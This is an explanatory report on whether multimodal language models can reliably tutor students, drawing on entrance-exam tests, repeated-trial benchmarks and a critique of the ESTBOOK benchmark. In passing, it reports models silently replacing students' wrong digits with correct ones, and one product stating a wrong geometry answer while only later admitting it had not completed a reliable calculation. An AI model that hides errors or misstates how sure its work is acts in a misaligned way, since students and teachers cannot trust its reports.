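# Are multimodal language models reliable enough to tutor students?

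## What would it mean for an AI tutor to be reliable?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It learns which words tend to come next from a very large body of writing. A multimodal language model ("model" from here on) also takes in images, tables or speech. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Students use them for homework and exam preparation, either directly or through products built on them, such as Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of the research, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) write that such systems reach millions of students.

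Text reaches a model as tokens, short pieces of words that the program turns into lists of numbers. For a picture, the program cuts the image into small square patches, an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a further layer converts those lists into the same form as the text tokens, so that words and picture sit in one sequence. *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026) summarizes this process. A patch measures 28 by 28 pixels in Claude, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, and 32 by 32 in OpenAI's current models. A table pasted as text keeps all its characters, though only the separators between them mark which figure belongs to which column. A photographed table is cut into patches like any other picture.

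A service may shrink a large image to fit its limits before the image is cut up, and detail can be lost. A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reaches the newer Claude models at 2,212 by 1,659, so a minus sign nine pixels long shrinks to five. OpenAI's default setting leaves the same photo at full size. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) printed random five-character codes on plain backgrounds and looked for the smallest lettering that each model read correctly half the time. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that was about 4 pixels high on a small image and 12 on an image 8,000 pixels wide. Pencil on squared paper is presumably harder to read than those clean printed characters.

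### The tutoring loop

Suppose a student has to solve 2(x + 3) = 14 and sends a photo of this working: 2x + 3 = 14, then 2x = 11, then x = 5.5. The right answer is 4. The student multiplied the x by 2, forgot to multiply the 3, and did everything after that correctly.

To reply well, a tutor has to read the material, solve the problem, work out what the student misunderstands, choose what help to give, and put it into words. These steps form the tutoring loop, so named because the student's response starts the next round. An error at any step can reach the student.

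| Step | A sound tutor | A tutor that slips | What the student receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Takes in 2x + 3 = 14 as written | Reads the 3 as a 6 | Help with subtraction, since the slip now seems to be 14 − 6 = 11 |
| Solve | Finds x = 4 | Repeats the student's mistake and finds 5.5 | Praise for a wrong answer |
| Work out the misunderstanding | Sees that the 2 never reached the 3 | Puts the error down to carelessness | Advice to check the sums, which were fine |
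| Choose the help | Picks a hint: what does the 2 multiply? | Picks the full solution | Something to copy |
| Put it into words | Asks that one question clearly | Writes 2 × 3 = 5 along the way | A second mistake on top of the first |

Here, a hint is partial help that does not state the answer. The loop also depends on clues, which are pieces of information in the question or from the student that bear on the answer. For example, "I doubled the x first" is a clue to the student's misunderstanding. If the photo cuts off the 14, the model lacks the clues to settle the question and should abstain, which means declining to answer or asking for a better photo. The model can also receive a correction, which is feedback that its answer is wrong and perhaps why.

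Models do make errors like the misreading in the first row, apparently partly because they have learned arithmetic. *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026) assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from recorded handwriting and asked models to copy them out. Nine of ten openly available models changed the wrong digit into the right one at least twice as often as their ordinary misreadings would predict. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 11 times where 1.6 were expected, though this was only about 1% of its readings. On photographs of real solutions, the open models wrote the correct value in place of a wrong one in 7% to 32% of readings. These corrections are convenient for someone who wants a clean copy, but they hide the mistakes a tutor needs to find.

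A model can also misread a student's work and still judge the answer correctly. If it reads the 3 as a 6, it will still correctly mark 5.5 as wrong. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, saw this pattern in handwritten homework from a university circuits course. Many misreadings did no harm when the grader only had to decide whether a solution contained a mistake, but they did more harm as the marking became more detailed, and tutoring needs detailed marking.

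Later in the loop, *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had set up, separates missed errors, where the tutor accepts a wrong answer, from false errors, where it rejects a right one. It also counts it as a failure when the tutor starts explaining without asking what the student has tried. A model that can solve the problem can still make these mistakes. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put questions about real students' handwritten mathematics to 11 models, and all of them did worst on the questions about student error. A model can also fail only at the last step, when it writes down its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small, fast models, and in 42 of them the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

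### Right once, right every time

The usual score for a model is its single-try accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly when each is asked once. But models generate text with some randomness, so a model can answer a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Every-time accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on all of several tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure as pass^k, where k is the number of tries.

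For one question the arithmetic is short. If the model has a chance p of being right on a single try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries are right is

pᵏ

A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time gets it right five times in a row only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Putting the average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) into the same formula usually gives the wrong number. Suppose two models both score 95% on a set of 100 questions. The first has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, so it gets all five tries right on about 77 of them. The second answers the same 95 questions correctly every time and the other 5 wrongly every time, so it gets all five tries right on 95. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, state formally that each question has its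 own p, so one has to compute pᵏ for each question before averaging.

Real models fall between these two. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 current models six times on each of 544 easy text and image prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a single-try accuracy of 91.2%. Raising that average to the fourth power predicts 69% for four correct tries out of four, but the measured figure was 87.8%. The gap is far larger in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which gave models business tasks such as changing a booking, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries. The same calculation for 20 tries predicts that it would succeed every time on about 0.03% of the tasks, but it did so on 47.5%.

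Repeated tries at a question are therefore far from independent. They share the question's difficulty, which matters most, but they can share other conditions too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists a common prompt template and cached state among the hidden ones, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise restricts the simple formula to independent runs. The dependence is even clearer in a tutoring chat, because the model's previous answer is part of its input when the student asks "are you sure?".

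Repeating a question can show a student that a model's answers vary, but it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in their strictest score to prompts that a model failed on all six tries. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) similarly found that overall scores on exam-style questions for a project-management certificate varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs, while the models could still be systematically wrong on particular questions.

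A tutor also meets each question in many versions, because students phrase it differently and worksheets change the names and numbers. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct tries on a prompt and on three close variants of it, Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 63.0%. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on single tries to 92.4%. These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary homework, because the benchmark includes only prompts that at least one of a panel of slightly older models got wrong. But rewording alone can change whether a model answers correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions without changing their meaning and found that 13 models switched between right and wrong on many of them. Mismatch rates exceeded 23% in the worst cases, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

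None of these numbers measures a tutor's teaching effect, which is the difference the tutor makes to what students can later do without it. A model with perfect every-time accuracy could have no teaching effect if, for instance, it gave students complete solutions to copy. A tutor that sometimes makes mistakes could still help its students more than a textbook would.

### How people evaluate tutors

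The easiest way to evaluate a model is to run it on questions with known answers and count the matches. ESTBOOK does this with test-preparation questions. An answer key makes it easy to repeat every question many times, so it suits both kinds of accuracy. It covers the solving step and, where the question includes a picture, part of the reading step, but it doesn't measure whether the model gives good hints.

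To evaluate hints and explanations, a person or another model scores the tutor's reply against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the reply located the mistake and whether it gave the answer away. People disagree on these judgments, often for good reasons. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes one expert who codes a hint as effective support while another, with an equally defensible view of teaching, thinks it gives the answer away. The paper adds that agreement doesn't prove raters right, since they can share the same misconception. For example, if they all count raised hands as engagement, they will agree with one another but miss the quiet student who is following closely.

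Models are much cheaper judges than teachers, but they have their own problems. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the same judge's majority over 50 repeats 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 repeats to reach 95%. These figures measure only whether the judge is consistent with itself. Thomas and colleagues report agreement of 0.38 to 0.58 between experts and models such as GPT-5 when labelling what tutors do in dialogues, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some developers also use a model to play the student, which makes thousands of practice sessions affordable. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulated student may be easier to teach than a real one, which would make the tutor look better than it is.

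Only a test of real students measures the teaching effect, and the cleanest such test is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign students to work with the tutor or an alternative, then test both groups without the tutor. They report the gap in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores spread; for a school programme, 0.1 SD is small and 0.4 SD is large. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, so a gap at the end is evidence about the tutor. But each result applies to one version of the tutor, one group of students and one alternative, and by the end of a trial that lasts a school year, the maker may have replaced the model. An average gain can also hide students whom the tutor misled, and a null result does not show which step of the loop failed.

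Trials are rare as well. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of tutoring by language models by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Seventy-six at least judged the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in people, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Most of what researchers know about these tutors therefore concerns their replies, though these counts are not a failure rate, because many of the studies never set out to measure learning.

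### Why a tutor needs more than a test-taker

An examiner can check a wrong answer against the key and deduct a mark, but a student who asks a tutor for help may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a beginner using a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 to work on an exercise that the researchers had designed to make the model fail. Over several attempts, the chatbot gave misleading replies and no correct solution, and the participant closed the session. The researchers see a danger that a learner in this position will decide the exercise is broken. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a beginner using a newer model is no better able to tell when its answer is wrong.

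Students cannot rely on a model to signal when its answer is wrong. Kelly and colleagues reviewed the prompts that models had failed and found an expression of doubt or an alternative answer in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not count doubts attached to correct answers, so it is unclear whether doubt is a useful signal of error. Students also cannot judge by how hard a question feels. Models tended to be less accurate in the benchmark categories where people were more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.64). People made mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, but had little trouble counting objects or reading text in a picture, which were among the models' weakest categories.

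Anthropic tells users to "carefully review and verify" Claude's interpretations of images. Teachers can do this, but it is mostly beyond a student who is stuck on the problem. One remedy is a supervised tutor, a model whose messages a person checks before the student sees them, but students doing homework at night usually have no one to do the checking. For them, much depends on the error rate per message, which is the share of the tutor's messages that contain a factual or mathematical mistake, and on whether the model abstains when it should. Even an error rate low enough to earn a top grade on an exam can expose a student to many false statements over a term.

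## How well do leading models answer exam questions now?

The best models now score as high as the strongest human candidates on printed exam questions, and sometimes higher. Most of the evidence comes from newspapers and companies that gave models real entrance exams soon after students took them. These tests differ in who marked the answers, which version of a product was tested and how many tries it had.

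### Entrance exams in 2026

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) takes place each November and weighs heavily in university admissions. In the Korea Times article *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) gave the new exam papers to three AI products and checked their answers against the official key. Jung used all 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions, but left out the English listening section.

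| Product | English, of 28 | Mathematics, of 46 | Wrong answers | Unanswered or unconfirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (paid) | 28 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity (free) | 27 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT (free) | 28 | 32 | 2 | 12 |

The free products lost most of their marks by not giving a firm answer. ChatGPT gave firm answers to 34 mathematics questions and got 32 (94%) right. For a student, twelve answers marked "unconfirmed" are much less harmful than twelve wrong ones. Perplexity skipped a chart and a function graph that it could not extract from the PDF files. Its one mistake is more worrying, because it picked the wrong area for a triangle inside a hexagonal prism and stated only later, in its replies to the reporter, that it had never completed a reliable calculation.

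Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking, because settings and tool use differed. Claude ran at its "High" effort setting and, according to its own output, used short computer programs to check two probability questions.

The University of Tokyo's entrance exam requires long written answers. LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, gave the 2026 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking as images, and teachers from Kawai Juku, a large chain of cram schools, marked the essays. According to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*, the model scored 503 out of 550 in sciences and 452 in humanities, compared with 453 and 434 for the best successful applicants. These totals include Japan's unified entrance exam, which all applicants take first. ChatGPT's accuracy on that exam was 97% across 15 subjects, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance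 exam subjects*.

GPT-5.2 performed very unevenly across the humanities subjects, earning about 90% in English but only 25% in world history. According to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, which relays a report in the financial newspaper Nikkei, the markers thought the model had the knowledge but connected it poorly. Some of its answers also ran over the length limit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 80% in world history, though its science total of 496 was slightly lower than GPT-5.2's. The weakness was therefore specific to one model, and a student who chose between the two by science score would have ended up with the one that was much worse at history essays.

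China's gaokao, the national college entrance exam, drew 12.9 million registrations in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), a Guangzhou newspaper, tested eight models on the exam and reported the results in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). It gave every model the same prompt and one try, and two experienced teachers marked the written answers independently without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied at 708 out of 750 in the physics stream. Both scores fall in the top range, where Guangdong province withholds candidates' exact results.

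The marking was careful, but the newspaper assembled the questions less carefully, from versions circulating online. Its article also praises iFlytek's model at unusual length, so the tie for first place deserves some caution. *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports a smaller test by the Chinese technology site 智东西, in which Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. The article is promotional in tone, but its mathematics score is in line with the Japanese and Korean results.

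India's JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, deducts marks for wrong answers, so guessing helps less. On the 2025 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 336.2 of 360 and the top human candidate scored 332, according to Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*. The figures come from ByteDance, a competitor of Google that was testing its own model on the same papers. Gemini's fractional score apparently comes from averaging five runs, so it reflects the model's average accuracy on a single attempt, not how reliably it gets the same question right every time.

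### Two years of change

In June 2024, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave that year's gaokao to seven models, including GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest. The models averaged 81% in English, 67% in Chinese and 36% in mathematics, according to Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China’s ‘gaokao’ language tests, low in math* (2024). At least three teachers marked each paper, and they weren't told until afterwards that AI had written the answers. The teachers found that the models remembered formulas well but had trouble applying them, and that some correct answers followed from faulty working. More than 500 AI teams also entered the preliminary round of a mathematics competition run by the Chinese company Alibaba that year. They averaged 18 points out of 120, and the best AI team scored 34, compared with 113 for the best human.

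In LifePrompt's tests on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, GPT-4 failed in 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached the pass mark in 2025, and GPT-5.2 outscored every successful applicant in 2026. ChatGPT's score in mathematics for science applicants rose from 38 points to the full 120 in one year, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). Part of the earlier shortfall was in the written explanations. The Asia Business Daily reports that the 2025 explanations had mistakes and missing steps, and that markers praised the reasoning in 2026.

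Much of this change is probably due to newer models working through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI built o1 to do this, and most leading models now do the same. In 2024, Cao Sanxing of the Communication University of China argued that the poor mathematics marks did not necessarily mean that the models reasoned poorly, because developers had put most of their effort into language. The later results support that view. They also show that findings from 2024 about models' mathematics are very weak evidence about the models students use now.

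### What an exam score leaves out

Contamination is a common worry with test scores. If the test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, the model can recall answers without being able to solve the problems. New entrance exams are a good defence against this. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 before applicants took the Tokyo exam, so the model cannot have learned those questions in training. A product with web search could still find published solutions, which is one reason it matters that tool use was not standardised in the Korean test.

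Students, however, mostly practise on old papers and altered versions of old questions. Models have probably seen many of the originals, so they may do best on the questions that reveal least about their ability. Wang Yuxin, a final-year student in Tianjin who uploads photos of her wrong answers to an AI tool, told Xinhua that it sometimes gives wrong steps for less common physics questions and adapted gaokao questions. When that happens, she checks her textbooks and teachers' explanations. This is one student's experience with a tool that the article does not name, but entrance-exam tests don't cover this kind of use.

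The exam pages were also clean print rather than photographed handwriting. But the formulas in the Korean PDF files still came through as garbled text, so Claude had to convert the pages into images to read them.

A model can also reach the correct answer by a method that does not help the student. In the gaokao test, 羊城晚报 found that some models skipped steps in the hardest mathematics problems and some used techniques from outside the syllabus. The answers were right, but an examiner might deduct marks for the working. Out-of-syllabus techniques are worse for a student, because the explanation then relies on mathematics they have not yet been taught.

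Above all, a model taking an entrance exam has no student to help, so the exam doesn't test whether it can find a misunderstanding or judge how much help to give. The written exam papers provide some evidence of how well a model can put an answer into words, but only for an examiner who already knows the subject.

Nor can a single paper settle how often a model goes wrong. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability 1 − e, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect paper on the 74 Korean questions is then

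(1 − e)⁷⁴

A model with an error rate of 1% would have about a 48% chance of a perfect score, and one with an error rate of 4% would still have about a 5% chance. Claude's perfect score is therefore compatible with an error rate of zero, but also with one mistake in every 50 questions, or even in every 30.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Unlike an entrance exam, Humanity's First Exam, the Google DeepMind test discussed earlier, consists of easy questions that a model has to answer correctly again and again. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, together with a contest on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions.

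Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions modelled on elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that it was simple, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd.

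The team then wrote variants of each question, changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture while keeping the task the same. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 families of four questions remained. Of these 544 questions, 316 include an image.

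Each of the 18 models had six tries at every question, without web search or other tools. The main score is the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row, four on each version of a question. If a model was right c times out of six on one version, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The score for a family is the product of these chances over its four versions. This is a severe rule. A model that slips once in six tries on one version, and never on the other three, gets 5/15, or a third, of the credit for that family.

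| Model | One try | Four tries, same question | Sixteen tries, four versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

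These are seven of the 18 models, each at the highest effort setting that Kelly and colleagues tried. None of the 18 was right every time, but almost every model solved almost every family at least once in sixteen tries, so very few failures happened because a model couldn't do the task at all.

The models at the two ends of the table fail in different ways. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right at least once in four tries on 83.6% of the questions but right all four times on only 52.6%, so it gave both right and wrong answers to 31% of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same two figures are 97.9% and 97.5%, so its results were mixed on only 0.4% of the questions and wrong all four times on 2.1%. Asking a question twice will therefore often expose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's mistakes, but almost never GPT-6.2 Astra's.

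Asking a slightly different version of the question would be a better check. Across the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had it on only one of the four versions. A teacher who tries out a product on a few worksheet questions can therefore miss a failure if they never type in the version that the model gets wrong. A second model is not a dependable check either. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and had little trouble with the other three.

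Some of the mistakes would be hard for a learner to spot. Kelly and colleagues had a model examine cases, and in about 40% of them the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model being tested had solved a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. The trouble Wang reports with adapted gaokao questions may have a similar cause.

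These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. On the original questions kept in the benchmark, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models were on a single try, and nobody asked them to repeat a question or answer the variants. They also worked without calculators, though the selection of questions favoured them.

For homework, the results by subject are more useful than the overall score. On mathematical and symbolic questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% even under the sixteen-try rule, and Gemini 4 Neon and Carbon both scored 97.5%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The best models are therefore much more reliable for a student who types in an equation than for one who photographs a diagram.

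Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions on the Korean paper correctly but scored only 63.0% under the sixteen-try rule, partly because of refusals. It declined to answer 1.6% of the time, apparently because of safety filters, and would have scored 67.4% without those refusals. A refusal is useless to a student, but it does not mislead. Even the adjusted score is far below what the perfect Korean result would suggest.

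### Free and paid products

Many school students presumably use free versions of AI models because they have little money of their own, but published scores usually come from other versions. The gaokao test used the best web version of each model with its reasoning set to the maximum, and the perfect score on Korea's CSAT came from a paid product. A student who reads about that score and then opens a free app may be using a much weaker model.

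In the Korean test, the paid product came from Anthropic and the free ones from two other companies, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from paying. Humanity's First Exam allows a comparison within one company. Under the sixteen-try rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and its small, fast GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6%. On the mathematical and symbolic questions, they scored 98.3% and 30.0%.

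A model can also become much less reliable when it reasons less before answering. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from high to low, its score on the mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Its score on picture questions, which was already lower at high effort, fell by only about three points. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed.

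Reasoning costs the company money, and free services commonly ration it or use smaller models. Kelly and colleagues tested models directly rather than through the apps students use, so their figures don't measure any particular free product. But the figures show how much two services from the same company could differ, even though both may look the same to a student and sound equally confident.

Some free products do well. Free ChatGPT answered every English reading question in the Korean test correctly, and free Perplexity missed only three of the 74 questions. But a school that wants to know whether its students have a reliable tutor needs results for the product they use, at the effort setting it runs on, rather than a score for the company's best model.

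## Why did one test-preparation benchmark find models unready, and does its verdict hold?

The 2026 entrance exams suggest that a leading model can solve almost any printed question a student might bring. But Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion after testing large language models (LLMs) on ESTBOOK, a large benchmark built from test-preparation material. They wrote in *Are LLMs Ready for English Standardized Tests?* that their results highlight "the under-preparedness of even the strongest LLMs to serve as reliable tutors". They revised the paper in 2026, with newer models and a new title, and kept that conclusion.

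Most of the benchmark's lowest scores are poor evidence of what the models can do. The benchmark is still worth examining closely because it covers material that students practise on and because those scores are startling.

### What ESTBOOK tests

ESTBOOK contains 10,576 questions of 29 types, covering five exams. Three are admissions tests: the SAT for American colleges, the GRE for graduate school and the GMAT for business school. The other two, TOEFL and IELTS, measure non-native speakers' English. Tang and colleagues collected the questions from released practice exams, preparation guides and free websites, and rebuilt the tables, figures and recordings. They included only questions with a fixed answer, so the benchmark has no essays or speaking tasks.

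Each version of the paper covers six models. The first included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The revision covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. It also adds the scores of five human testers. GPT-5, the newest of these models, came out in August 2025 and is well behind the current ones.

Every model answered under three kinds of prompt. The first included solved examples. The second, chain-of-thought, instructed the model to write out its reasoning step by step. The third, tree-of-thought, instructed it to explore several lines of reasoning and pick the best.

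In the revision, *From Test-Taking To Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues also argue more broadly that a good AI tutor must reason faithfully, explain how to solve a problem and diagnose the student's misconception, and that counting right answers doesn't measure these abilities. So they split each kind of question into three steps. For a question about a table, the model has to work out what to compare, find the right figures, then do the calculation. For a word problem, it has to recognise the kind of problem, write the equation, then solve it. When they tested a later step, they supplied the correct results of the earlier ones, so an early mistake couldn't affect the later scores.

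One of their examples asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd integers that add up to 111. Claude recognised the kind of problem but wrote x + (x + 1) + (x + 2) = 111, which describes any three consecutive integers. Odd numbers are two apart, so the equation should be

x + (x + 2) + (x + 4) = 111

and the answer is 35. Claude's equation gives 36, which is even. Separating the steps is useful here, because a tutor that makes this mistake needs help with setting up equations and none with arithmetic.

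In terms of the tutoring loop, all three steps belong to reading and solving.

### The scores behind the verdict

The worst results come from two GMAT question types. In Integrated Reasoning, candidates combine information from tables, charts and text. GPT-5 scored between 11.8% and 20.3% on it, depending on the prompt, while the human testers averaged 59.2%. In Data Sufficiency, candidates decide whether the information given is enough to answer a question. GPT-5 scored between 13.5% and 40.8% on it, while the testers scored 52.0%.

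Five people are a small sample, and their scores varied widely on some question types. The standard deviation was 14.2 percentage points on SAT algebra but only 6.5 on Integrated Reasoning, so the choice of testers can hardly explain the gap of about 40 points there.

The rest of the results look very different. Tang and colleagues compared the testers with the best model on each of the 29 question types. The best model scored higher on 21 types, and the difference was statistically significant on 18 of them. The testers scored higher on the other eight, which contain about 22% of the questions, and significantly so on six. This comparison favours the models somewhat, because it uses whichever combination of model and prompt turned out best. Still, a reader who saw only these results would probably conclude that the models were better at the test than the people, but very weak on numerical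 and data questions.

The verdict therefore depends heavily on how reliable the numerical and data scores are. A model that reads a business table correctly 12% of the time is plainly unfit to teach from one. But if a fault in the test caused that score, the case for unreadiness loses its most striking evidence.

### A question about falling revenue

To explain the Integrated Reasoning scores, Tang and colleagues describe a question with a table of sales by region and quarter, and a short text on what affected sales. According to the text, a new competitor entered the European market in the second quarter. The question asks which region had the largest relative drop in revenue between the first quarter and the second. The published case does not include the figures, so these are invented:

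| Region | First quarter | Second quarter | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Asia | 150 | 129 | 21 | 14% |
| Europe | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |

The relative drop is the fall divided by the starting value:

(first quarter − second quarter) / first quarter

The answer is Europe because it lost the largest share of its revenue, although Asia lost the largest amount. A student who picks Asia probably calculated the losses correctly but forgot to divide each one by the region's original revenue.

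Tang and colleagues describe three failures on this question. GPT-4o and Claude did not connect the competitor in the text with the European row of the table. Gemini missed the clue about the competitor and also failed to compare the percentage drops.

Only the last of these has to lead to a wrong answer. The clue offers a reason why European sales fell, but the table already shows how much they fell. The answer would still be Europe if the sentence about the competitor were deleted or if the competitor were moved to Asia. In the second case, a model that trusted the story over the arithmetic would get the question wrong. Ignoring the clue is therefore right, at least for a question about the size of the drop.

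The clue would matter if the question asked for the likely cause, but it could not replace missing figures, because a new competitor might reduce a region's sales by 2% or by 40%.

This also affects how a tutor should help. A tutor that followed the published diagnosis would tell the student to look for the competitor, which would teach them to guess from the story. The tutor should instead ask the student who chose Asia about the denominator: "21 out of how much?"

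The failure to compare percentages is real, and Tang and colleagues report it more widely. On GRE questions about charts, models sometimes picked out the right part of a chart but failed to turn an absolute difference into a percentage. In another GMAT example, GPT-4V had to find the product with the highest profit margin, but it subtracted costs from the number of units sold instead of from revenue. A learner may well miss this mistake because the subtraction itself is correct.

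### Which step goes wrong?

The revision includes a test with distractors, which are wrong options written to attract anyone who makes a particular mistake. Some are partly true, repeating words from the passage but drawing a conclusion it doesn't support. Some rely on information outside the question. Others result from a faulty or unfinished calculation. In the revenue example, "Asia" is a distractor for anyone who compares absolute drops.

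Tang and colleagues found that distractors misled models mostly at the second step, where the models had to connect the problem with particular words, figures or equations. The models then tended to give a plausible justification for the wrong option. In calculations, for example, they often accepted an intermediate result as the final answer. On reading questions, they filled in missing information with assumptions.

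This part of ESTBOOK is the closest to tutoring. Students often choose distractors, and a tutor that can reason its way to the same wrong answer will praise them for it. The test also measures the more useful skill of seeing why an option is tempting, but only indirectly, because rejecting "Asia" is easier than working out why the student chose it.

Two appendices give different accounts of where solutions break down. One describes a V shape, in which models do well at the first step, badly at the second and well again at the third. The other states that the third step consistently scores 20 to 30 points below the first, and puts success at carrying out solutions at 42% to 65%. These results may come from different tests, but they lead to different advice. Under the first account, a tutor should double-check how it sets up a problem, while under the second it should also hand the calculation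 to a separate program.

The step scores are also hard to compare, because each step has its own measure. The first step is a classification, scored right or wrong. For the second, Tang and colleagues mostly used strict measures, such as the overlap between the sentences a model picked out and the correct ones. For the third, they used either a measure that gives partial credit for near misses in a calculation, or BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and tends to give fairly high marks to any text on the right subject. A model could therefore score high, then low, then high again without reasoning any worse on the second step.

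### What a different prompt changed

Tang and colleagues traced the trouble to the second step and wrote four additional instructions to address it. For tables, the model had to plan its lookup first and match each item in the text to a place in the table. For mathematics, it had to write out and check each equation before calculating. For reading, it had to quote its evidence, and for vocabulary and grammar, it had to outline the sentence's structure. The baseline was ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

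| Question type | Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMAT Integrated Reasoning | Match text to table | 13.8 → 59.7% | 16.0 → 71.9% | 15.0 → 69.4% |
| GRE Data Interpretation | Match text to table | 56.0 → 72.5% | 36.5 → 68.4% | 25.7 → 52.1% |
| GMAT Problem Solving | Check equations | 34.3 → 48.2% | 31.1 → 53.6% | 24.5 → 41.0% |
| SAT algebra | Check equations | 44.0 → 61.5% | 53.2 → 74.8% | 52.6 → 65.2% |
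| GRE reading | Quote the evidence | 77.8 → 93.5% | 87.1 → 90.4% | 69.3 → 84.1% |

The first row undercuts the verdict. With one extra instruction, GPT-5 rose by 56 points and passed the human testers' 59.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 also passed that score, as did GPT-4V, by half a point. The original scores were therefore not caused by an inability to solve these questions. Tang and colleagues similarly describe the weakness as often a matter of procedure rather than vision. But their claim that a lookup plan "perfectly mitigates" reading the wrong axis or column is too strong, since GPT-4V still missed more than a quarter of the GRE data questions.

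A prompt could raise a score this much by making the model look up figures more carefully, or by making it state its final answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. We would have to read the failed answers to tell which happened. If the second explanation is right, the first column of scores measures how the model formats its answers.

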